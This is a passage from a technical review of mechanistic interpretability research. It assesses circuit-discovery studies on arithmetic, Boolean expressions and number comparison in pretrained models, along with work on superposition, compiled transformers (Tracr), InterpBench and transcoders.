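### Addition with numbers of different lengths

Sun studied the pretrained model gemma-2-2b on sums of two numbers with one to eight digits each, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. Each prompt began with three worked examples. At a similarity of 0.6, the 64 soft circuits form roughly five clusters:

| Cluster | Example |
|---|---|
| Numbers of equal length | 6+6 digits |
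| Lengths that differ by one | 6+7 digits |
| Second number has one digit | 8+1 digits |
| First number longer | 8+2 digits |
| Second number longer | 2+8 digits |

Sun also tested Gemma on 1,000 sums of each type. The model was generally more accurate when the longer number came first, and in some cases swapping the two lengths changed accuracy by more than 20 points. A model that had learned that a+b equals b+a could swap the numbers before adding them, so Sun concludes that Gemma does not follow this rule. The accuracy gap is enough to show that the model treats the two orders differently. The clusters also show that different connections matter for the two orders, though not for every pair of lengths, since sums of 6+7 and 7+6 digits are in the same cluster.

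Sun similarly argues that the model does not build long sums from short ones. If it did, it should reuse its circuit for adding two 6-digit numbers when it adds a 6-digit number to a 7-digit one, but these two problem types are in different clusters, and accuracy drops steeply between them. Within a cluster, accuracy falls smoothly with length. For numbers of equal length and for sums with a one-digit second number, an exponential curve explains over 99% of the variance. This close fit is weak evidence that the model repeats one procedure, because the curve has three adjustable parameters and each cluster provides at most eight points.

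### From different circuits to different algorithms

The clusters could also arise if the model used the same method for every problem but the digits were in different places. Gemma's tokenizer makes each digit a separate token. In 12+345678, the two units digits are seven tokens apart, while in 345678+12 they are three apart. The model might use different attention heads to bring the digits together, but the same MLPs to add them. Researchers could test this by padding the shorter number with zeros, so that matching digits are equally far apart in both orders.

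The scores also combine all token positions, which can distort a ranking. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe two ways this happens. A connection that helps at one position and harms at another can score near zero, and a connection with small effects at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. In GPT-2 small, on a task of completing a sentence with the right name, they found that cancellation between positive and negative scores changed 17% of the top 1% of connections, while using a different sample of prompts changed about 4%. Longer numbers add positions, so the ranking could change with length even if the model treats every digit the same way.

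EAP-IG also adds uncertainty. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated circuit searches on resampled prompts in three pretrained models. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of the connections that appeared in either. With different settings, one circuit in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct shared less than 9% with the typical circuit for the same task. These figures compare selected sets of connections, so they aren't directly comparable with Sun's threshold of 0.6. But they show that Sun's analysis needs a baseline, such as the similarity between results from two random samples of 6+2-digit sums, which Sun does not give. Noise alone is unlikely to put so many related lengths in the same cluster, but it could shift the boundaries between clusters.

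An earlier version of the work, *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (Sun, Sun and Shepard, 2024), patched only the attention heads of the same model and compared their effects with an ordinary correlation. It described three groups: sums of numbers of equal length, sums with at least one one-digit number, and all other sums. Sums of 3+6 and 6+3 digits were therefore in the same group in 2024 but in different clusters in 2025. Leaving out the MLPs was a serious flaw because they perform much of the calculation in other pretrained models.

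The number of clusters also depends on the threshold, rising from one at 0.4 to one for every combination of lengths as the threshold approaches 1. About 80% of the clusters appear between 0.58 and 0.79, so 0.6 is near the start of a rapid increase. Sun also mapped the soft circuits with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together, and found the same groups without a threshold. But t-SNE can make a continuous range look like separate groups, especially at Sun's setting, which uses only about three neighbours of each point.

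Even if the clusters are real, they are only correlated with accuracy. Sun and colleagues proposed their 2024 groups after seeing where accuracy changed, so they did not predict the match between circuits and accuracy in advance. Accuracy could also influence the measured circuits, because the scores measure changes in the model's own predictions, right or wrong. If the model often gets certain sums wrong, the soft circuit for those sums partly describes how it produces errors.

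A better test is to take a circuit found on one type of problem and run it on another. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this for a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They extracted 75 circuits from prompts with common, less common and rare tokens. The circuits looked different, but connections found with one kind of token also improved performance on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The method can detect real differences, since it did so in small transformers trained to use two separate rules. For addition, the equivalent test would keep only the connections found on sums of a six-digit number plus a two-digit number, then measure accuracy when the two-digit number comes first.

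Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) take a view closer to Sun's in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. When GPT-2 small chooses between singular and plural verbs, its circuits for two groups of sentence patterns hardly overlap. They argue that a person would use one algorithm for all the patterns, so the model must have redundant ones. Their evidence mainly shows which connections matter, whereas Makou and colleagues also tested what the connections do. The two studies also varied different things. Changing the length of a number alters the layout of the prompt, so Sun's experiment is more like changing the sentence pattern than changing the words.

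Sun accepts that two different soft circuits can implement the same procedure, but thinks the measure should distinguish them. A model with duplicate mechanisms needs a longer description than one with a single mechanism, and learning theory gives weaker guarantees that it will generalize. Researchers who care about the algorithm could replace rank correlation with a measure that compares what the components compute. Sun's argument supports preferring models without duplicates, but not the stronger claim that Gemma adds by different algorithms. If Gemma uses a bag of heuristics, as Nikankin and colleagues argue for similar models, even the number of algorithms would be hard to define.

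### Boolean expressions with and without parentheses

Sun applied the same measure to phi-1.5, a pretrained model with over a billion parameters and about 128,000 connections. The Boolean expressions had one to nine words and up to six levels of nested parentheses. Sun analysed three sets of operators separately: "not" alone, "not" with "and", and all three of "not", "and" and "or".

Parentheses can't change the value of an expression whose only operator is "not". Both "not not True" and "not (not (True))" are true. Evaluating such an expression is a parity problem, since the value depends only on the last word and on whether the number of "nots" is odd or even. Yet adding parentheses lowered phi-1.5's accuracy by 40% (Sun doesn't specify whether this means percentage points) and changed the model's answers. The soft circuits for expressions with and without parentheses also differed by more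 than chance would explain. This change of circuit is a fault, because both ways of writing the expression present the same problem.

With "and", parentheses can change the meaning. By the usual order of operations, "not True and False" means "(not True) and False", which is false, while "not (True and False)" is true. The model has to use the parentheses to get both right, so Sun considers a change of circuit appropriate. The circuits did change, while accuracy stayed about the same and the answers were more consistent. Results were similar for all three operators.

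The circuits therefore changed for every set of operators, but accuracy fell only when "not" was the sole operator. Sun could not identify this failure from the measure alone and also needed the accuracy figures and knowledge of what parentheses mean. Sun acknowledges that more stability is not always better. A correct method also doesn't have to change its circuit when parentheses matter, because an evaluator that always works from the innermost parentheses outwards could use the same components for every expression.

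### One set of weights for every depth

Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, built an evaluator of this kind. It is a transformer with 280 parameters that applies its single layer repeatedly. Each pass replaces all the innermost expressions with their values, so an expression with d levels of operations takes d passes. The model stops when no parentheses are left.

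To find the innermost expressions, the model counts parentheses from both ends. For ((1 ∨ 0) ∧ (¬ 0)), where ∧ means AND and ¬ means NOT, the counts are:

| Token | ( | ( | 1 | ∨ | 0 | ) | ∧ | ( | ¬ | 0 | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened minus closed, from the left | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Closed minus opened, from the right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

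The highest count is 2. The tokens that reach it in either row form two separate stretches, (1 ∨ 0) and (¬ 0). Within each stretch, attention adds up the vectors of the operator and its inputs at the operator's position. This loses the order of the inputs, but AND and OR don't depend on it. The MLP then looks up the result in a table of eight cases, with three each for AND and OR and two for NOT. The model writes the result at the operator's position, clears the rest of the stretch and leaves all other tokens unchanged. The first pass produces (1 ∧ 1) and the second produces 1.

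Ito and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights, the model evaluates every fully parenthesized expression correctly. They also trained the model from random weights on expressions with one or two levels, and nine of ten runs reached an exact solution. The trained models answered every test question correctly on expressions with 3 to 30 levels, with 100 questions per level and expressions of up to 7,441 tokens.

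Repeating a layer is not enough to get this result. Ito and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers that reuse their weights, with three kinds of position encoding, and supplied the number of passes. The models that learned the one- and two-level expressions scored only 50–61% at three levels, where guessing gives 50%. The successful design has most of the algorithm built in, including the parenthesis counter, the separation into stretches and the rule for stopping. Training only has to determine which tokens to count, where attention should send information and what the table contains. The design needs every parenthesis written out and does not directly support long addition with carries.

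One problem with inferring algorithms from circuits is that models can implement the same algorithm with different weights. The trained models all learned to count parentheses as the researchers had designed, and they were accurate at every depth, but their attention weights often differed from the hand-built ones. Conversely, the 2025 paper *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found that four of 56 candidate logical formulas fit the same small XOR network.

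### A comparison task in six models

Circuits can also differ between models that do the same task equally well. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a paper from a student workshop at the ACL conference, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked six pretrained models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" Every model answered at least 98% correctly. They swapped the two numbers to reverse the answer, then patched attention heads at the last token between the two prompts. A score of 1 again means full recovery.

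| Model | Scores of the two strongest heads | Layer of the strongest head | Where "yes" and "no" prompts separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7b | 0.32, 0.28 | 17 | after layer 17 |
| Qwen2.5-3b | 0.37, 0.20 | 24 | after layer 24 |
| Qwen3-4b | 0.33, 0.17 | 22 | after layer 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7b | 0.22, 0.13 | 18 | after layer 18 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.23, 0.09 | 15 | by layer 13 |
| Gemma2-9b | 0.08, 0.07 | 25 | partly by layer 18 |

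The last column describes the residual stream at the final token, plotted along the two directions in which it varies most. In the four Qwen models, the two kinds of prompt separate only after the layer with the strongest head. Adding or subtracting one of the main directions in such a head's output shifted the model's preference between "yes" and "no" and often reversed its answer. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the heads create the signal. In Llama and Gemma, the prompts separate earlier, so the strongest heads seem to pass on a signal that already exists.

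The evidence that model families differ is stronger for Gemma than for Llama. No head stands out in Gemma, but Llama's strongest head stands out more than Qwen2.5-7b's. The evidence for Llama therefore depends on the plots, which show only two directions. A Qwen model could represent the answer in a less prominent direction before its strongest head acts, so a linear probe on the whole residual stream would be a better test. Four of the six models come from one developer, and their similarity may reflect shared training data and design choices.

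In Qwen2.5-3b, the same two heads had the highest scores for two-, four- and eight-digit numbers. Both numbers in a question always had the same length, so this result agrees with Sun's finding that sums of equal-length numbers use similar circuits. Questions such as "Is 87 > 1923?" would test whether the same heads still matter when the lengths differ.

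## Testing theory and tools on networks with known logic circuits

Sun's results depend on how well a search method scores the connections of a model whose true circuit nobody knows. Researchers can test such methods by choosing a circuit, making a network that contains it, and checking whether the analysis recovers it. Starting from a chosen circuit also helps with the theoretical question of how many logic gates a network can compute with a given number of neurons. If many gates share the same neurons, no separate part of the network corresponds to any one gate, so a tool that looks for such parts will not find them.

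### Computing every AND with shared neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) studies a task called Universal AND. The input has m bits, at most s of which are 1, and the network has to compute the AND of every pair of bits. With 100 bits there are 4,950 pairs. The obvious solution gives each pair its own neuron, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). A network with fewer neurons than pairs computes in superposition, meaning it computes more functions than it has neurons.

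In their construction, each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs and subtracts 1, so it is active when at least two inputs in its subset are 1. A neuron that reads ten inputs serves 45 pairs. To find the AND of inputs 1 and 2, a linear readout averages all the neurons that read both. Suppose there are four of these, with the subsets {1,2,5}, {1,2,6,9}, {1,2,7} and {1,2,8}:

| Active inputs | Neuron outputs | Average | Correct answer |
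|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 5 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 6, 9 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.25 | 1 |

Interference from other active inputs causes the errors. A cut-off at 0.5 still gives the right answer in every row. If 20 neurons read inputs 1 and 2, and only one of them also read input 5, the error from input 5 would shrink to 0.05. But if inputs 1, 5, 6, 7 and 8 were all active, the four neurons would average 1 even though input 2 is off. So the method works only when few inputs are active at once.

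Hänni and colleagues prove how many neurons are enough to keep every readout error below ε. For a fixed s, and leaving out constants, the numbers grow as follows:

| Task | Neurons per layer |
|---|---|
| All pairs, with a separate coordinate for each input | log⁸m / ε² |
| All pairs, with the inputs already in superposition | √m / ε², times powers of log m |
| A circuit of many layers, each m gates wide | m^(2/3), times powers of log m |

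The network for the last task needs two layers for each layer of the circuit, because one of them has to correct the readout errors before they grow.

These bounds describe very large networks. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculate that log⁸m, with logarithms in base 2, is about 25 billion for a million inputs. This is fewer neurons than the obvious solution of one per pair, because a million inputs form 500 billion pairs. For 100 inputs, the formula gives 3.8 million neurons, while the obvious solution needs only 4,950. Smaller networks may still do better than the theorem guarantees.

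Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of inputs readable without any training. The readout for a pair adds the activations of neurons whose weights for the two inputs have the same sign and subtracts the activations of neurons whose weights have opposite signs. When both inputs are active, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and weights of opposite sign partly cancel, so the first group is more active on average. A linear probe can therefore find the AND of two features even in a model that never uses it.

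### Storing features and computing them

A layer can store far more features than it can compute. If only a few features are active at a time, the number it can store grows exponentially with its width. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove that, under certain assumptions, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features.

The core of the proof is counting how many different functions one network design must be able to compute. Suppose the design must be able to output 4,950 given ANDs in any order, with the weights alone determining the order. There are 4,950! possible orders, so the weights must hold at least log₂(4,950!) bits, or about 54,000. At eight bits per weight, this takes about 6,700 weights, the number in one layer of 82 neurons that each read 82 values. Adler and Shavit extend the argument to networks that make some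 mistakes. They also construct networks that come close to the limit and give exact answers when only a few inputs are active.

The construction by Hänni and colleagues has a width that grows only as √m while the number of pairs grows as m². Shi and colleagues explain that this does not break the limit, because the two results concern different tasks. Adler and Shavit's limit applies to a design that must handle every possible list of ANDs. Universal AND is one fixed task, so its weights do not have to specify which ANDs to compute or in what order.

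### What trained networks learn

The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may find others. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on Universal AND, usually with 1,000 ReLU neurons and 100 inputs, exactly three of them active. A second layer of weights read out the AND of each pair. The networks learned to share neurons, but much more widely than in the proofs' construction. Each neuron read all 100 inputs, with weights that took one of two values, typically 0.1 for about three-quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest.

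For inputs 1 and 2, this divides the neurons into four classes. Class A has the positive weight for both inputs, class C has the negative weight for both, and B1 and B2 have the positive weight only for input 1 or only for input 2. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, the outputs are:

| Neuron class | Neither input active | Only input 1 | Only input 2 | Both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
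| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readout: 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is AND. A different readout of the same neurons, (20/3)(B1 + B2 − 2C), gives XOR. A third active input adds either 0.1 or −0.25 to each neuron's input, which makes these values noisy, but the readout can reduce the noise by averaging over hundreds of neurons. Every neuron contributes to every answer, even when the network has enough neurons to give each pair of inputs its own neuron.

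With about ten or more active inputs, the networks learned worse solutions, especially when they had no more neurons than inputs. Some only added the two inputs, outputting roughly 0.4 for one active input and 0.8 for two. Others left the first layer's weights at their random starting values and relied on the readout.

Newgas argues that the dense solution performs better because averaging over many noisy neurons works better than averaging over a few cleaner ones. The supporting calculation is approximate, and the experiment is too small to test the theory's sparse construction. In that construction, a neuron connects to each input with probability log²m/√d, where m is the number of inputs and d is the number of neurons. For 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, this probability is 0.67 with natural logarithms, so the construction would not be sparse either.

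*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) showed on another task that training can also find a sparse code. The network has 50 neurons and must output the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, about two of which are active at a time. An earlier version of this experiment seemed to show computation in superposition, but according to Shi and colleagues, a later analysis traced its advantage to an accidental mixing of the inputs in the training targets. Without the mixing, networks trained on squared error handled half the inputs perfectly and ignored the rest.

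Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced the squared error with its fourth power, which penalizes large errors more heavily. Suppose a network can either make an error of 1 on one input and none on another, or an error of 0.7 on both. The total squared errors are almost equal, at 1 and 0.98, but the total fourth powers are 1 and 0.48. With the new loss, the network computed all 100 functions about equally well. It gave each input a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10–12 codes.

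They tested the codes by moving the activity that one input produced onto the neurons of another input's code. For every pair of codes with the same length, the largest output was then the one for the second input. A network rebuilt from the codes and three adjustable numbers had 1.13 times the loss of the trained network, compared with 28 times for a network that ignored half the inputs.

The codes resemble Hänni and colleagues' random subsets, but the network computes ReLUs of continuous numbers instead of ANDs. Together with Newgas's results, this shows that the way trained networks share neurons can depend on the task and the loss. Methods that search for a small set of connections would be much better suited to the sparse code than to Newgas's dense circuit.

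### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that makes test cases by translating programs directly into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. One example computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The program marks each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0, then averages the marks up to each position. For the input x, a, c, x, the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

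The compiler first builds a graph of the program's operations and works out which values each can produce. It turns each operation on a single position into an MLP, and each operation that combines positions into an attention head. It then arranges these parts in layers, gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, and writes the weight matrices. In the example, an MLP writes the marks and a head in the next attention layer averages them. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and two for the program's variables.

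Tracr cannot combine attention rules with every logical operator. Suppose one rule selects earlier tokens and another selects tokens equal to "x", and a token scores 1 for each rule it satisfies. An attention head can implement "and" by weighting high scores so heavily that tokens with a score of 2 get almost all the attention. "Or" requires equal attention to tokens with scores of 1 and 2, which this weighting prevents. Lindner and colleagues prove that this problem affects almost any pair of rules whose variables have separate directions, so the programmer has to compute a combined variable first.

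Compiled transformers are unusually easy to analyse because most of their weights are zero and they have no superposition. To make them more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x"-counting model still worked with six dimensions. A compressed sorting model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. It encoded the target position as a single number, whereas the original used a separate direction for each position, so the program no longer reliably described how the compressed model worked.

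### Training a transformer to contain a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary-looking transformers to follow a given program, with each step assigned to an attention head or MLP. During training, they replaced a step's value on one input with its value from another input, made the same swap in the output of the assigned component, and penalized any difference between the program's final output and the transformer's.

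Take the formula (a and b) or c, with one head assigned to "a and b". For a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, the answer is 0. If we replace the value of "a and b" with its value from a second input where a = b = 1, the program's answer becomes 1. The transformer must also answer 1 when we replace the assigned head's output with its output on that second input.

Interchange intervention training alone doesn't stop components without an assigned step from influencing the answer. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues also swapped those components' values and penalized any change in the output, a method they call strict interchange intervention training. InterpBench contains 86 small transformers trained this way, 85 from Tracr programs and one from a simplified version of a known language circuit.

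Gupta and colleagues found that swapping the values of components outside the circuit, or replacing them with averages, had little effect in the models they tested, but setting them to zero (zero ablation) did affect the output. They acknowledge that the intended circuits may therefore not be entirely accurate descriptions of the models, although zero ablation is itself unreliable.

### How search methods score

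Gupta and colleagues ran five circuit-discovery methods on 16 of the models. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random connection from outside the circuit.

| Method | How it finds connections | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | patches connections one at a time and drops those with little effect | best overall |
| EAP-IG | estimates effects from gradients at several points between two inputs | no significant difference from ACDC |
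| Subnetwork probing, on connections | learns which connections to keep | significantly worse than ACDC |
| Subnetwork probing, on components | learns which components to keep | significantly worse than ACDC |
| EAP | estimates effects from a single gradient | poor |

If we draw one score from ACDC and one from component-level subnetwork probing, ACDC's is higher about 74% of the time. Earlier tests on circuits that researchers had found by hand had not shown a clear difference between these two methods. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC, but a test on only 16 models could easily miss a moderate difference.

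EAP-IG's good result lends some support to Sun's comparison of circuits for addition and Boolean expressions, which used the same method. But that result comes from small models with one circuit each, and the score used ignores the order among connections outside the circuit, which Sun's rank correlation takes into account.

Pretrained models have no known circuit to check results against. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) covers five models and four tasks, including arithmetic. One part compares methods for finding circuits by how faithfully circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's behaviour, so a circuit can score well without being the one the model uses. Across the benchmark, methods that estimate the effects of a model's parts or learn which parts to keep did best.

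The other part tests whether a method can find where a model represents a particular variable. If the method has found the right place, changing the representation there should affect the model's behaviour as changing the variable would. The best method, distributed alignment search, uses examples of such changes to learn which directions in the model's activations represent the variable. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of features without information about the variable, did no better than the model's ordinary neurons.

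*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that competition entries improved on the original methods. Combining several circuit searches and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well, which fits Méloux and colleagues' finding that the same search method can give different circuits on different samples of prompts. For finding variables, methods with nonlinear functions improved substantially on the original ones. They need careful controls, because a flexible function, like a flexible probe, may compute part of the variable itself.

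### Replacing MLPs with sparse features

Researchers can replace some of a model's components with parts that are easier to interpret, instead of searching among the originals. A transcoder is a wide layer trained to reproduce an MLP's output while keeping only a few of its own features active at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The analysis of 36+59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku used cross-layer transcoder features.

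This freedom can hide a real intermediate step, which is the concern of a post titled *Cross-Layer Transcoders are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*. A small logic circuit shows how it can happen. Suppose that a model's first MLP computes g = a AND b, and its second computes h = g AND c. A faithful replacement has one feature for g in the first layer and one for h in the second, so both are active when a, b and c are all 1. A cross-layer transcoder can produce the same outputs with two features that both read the first layer:

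- F = ReLU(a + b + c − 2), which contributes 1 to both g and h
- G = ReLU(a + b − c − 1), which contributes 1 to g only

| a, b, c | g | h | Active features, faithful version | Active features, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| all others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both versions reproduce the MLP outputs exactly, but the shortcut never has more than one active feature, so training for sparsity favours it. A diagram of the shortcut would show a, b and c leading directly to h. This would misrepresent the original model, because if we set g to 0 when all three inputs are 1, the model's h becomes 0, while the shortcut still predicts 1. A single-layer transcoder cannot take this shortcut because it needs a feature in the second layer to produce h.

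The example shows that the incentive exists, but not how often trained transcoders learn shortcuts because of it. Shortcuts matter most for questions about the order of steps, such as how a carry passes between columns or how a model links two logical rules. A transcoder that uses a shortcut could still identify the right inputs.

A known circuit in a pretrained model offers a partial check on an interpretability tool. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work had found neurons that raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones, whatever the starting year. The transcoder also had features that favour later years, but they split the computation differently. One strongly favoured years above 60 almost regardless of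 the starting year, so it could raise the score of 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14.

The difference does not prove that the transcoder skipped a step. The researchers selected features from a single prompt, which used the year 1711, so they may have missed features that matter for other years. They also examined one feature at a time, although several together might produce the right pattern.

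Ordinary neurons may be a better starting point than researchers used to think. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) kept only the most active neurons in an MLP and applied a trained linear map to their combined output. Replacing the MLP with this changed the model's predictions less than replacing it with a transcoder, even though the transcoder reproduced the MLP's output more accurately. Part of what transcoders capture therefore seems to have little effect on the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the researchers trained the linear map partly to preserve the predictions, while transcoders are usually trained to reproduce the MLP's output.

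They also found that many transcoder features nearly copy single neurons. In many of the 13 transcoders they tested, these copies made up about half or more of all feature activity in late layers. The copies reappeared when they retrained a transcoder from a different random start, while the other features varied more. Transcoders were better than single neurons at isolating narrow patterns such as particular two-word phrases, which almost no neuron picked out.

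These results support Arora and colleagues' use of individual neurons to study addition in Llama. They don't settle the concern about skipped steps, because a feature can match a real neuron at one layer and still stand in for neurons at later layers. Using the model's own neurons avoids this shortcut, since each neuron writes only to the output of its own layer.

### From built-in circuits to learned ones

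Methods that use gradients are an exception to Gupta and colleagues' claim that InterpBench is a worst-case test, meaning that a method that can't find the circuit in these small models will not give faithful results in large ones. Gupta and colleagues found that their models have very small gradients, possibly because training continued until the models matched the program perfectly. EAP's poor score may therefore partly reflect how they made the models. Lindner and colleagues similarly warn that some methods might depend on properties of real models that compiled ones lack.

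Success on networks with known circuits is also limited evidence, and Lindner and colleagues recommend treating it as a minimum requirement. In InterpBench, each step of the program belongs to a particular head or MLP, and strict training stops everything else from affecting the answer. A circuit that forms without such guidance can be spread over many components. In Quirke and colleagues' subtraction model, several heads delivered the borrow together, and ablating any one of them made almost no difference. A method could do well on all 86 InterpBench models and still miss that group. Newgas's networks would be harder still, because every neuron helps to compute every AND.

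The networks that learned to share neurons could provide a different kind of test, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use theirs to evaluate interpretability methods. Their network learned its circuit in training, without a program to follow, but the researchers know that circuit only through their own analysis, which doesn't yet explain all the variation in the weights. If a tool's results differed from their analysis on those details, the tool's results might be right. Gupta and colleagues suggest training many known circuits into the same transformer. Researchers would then still know the correct circuits, and could test whether a method can separate circuits that share components.
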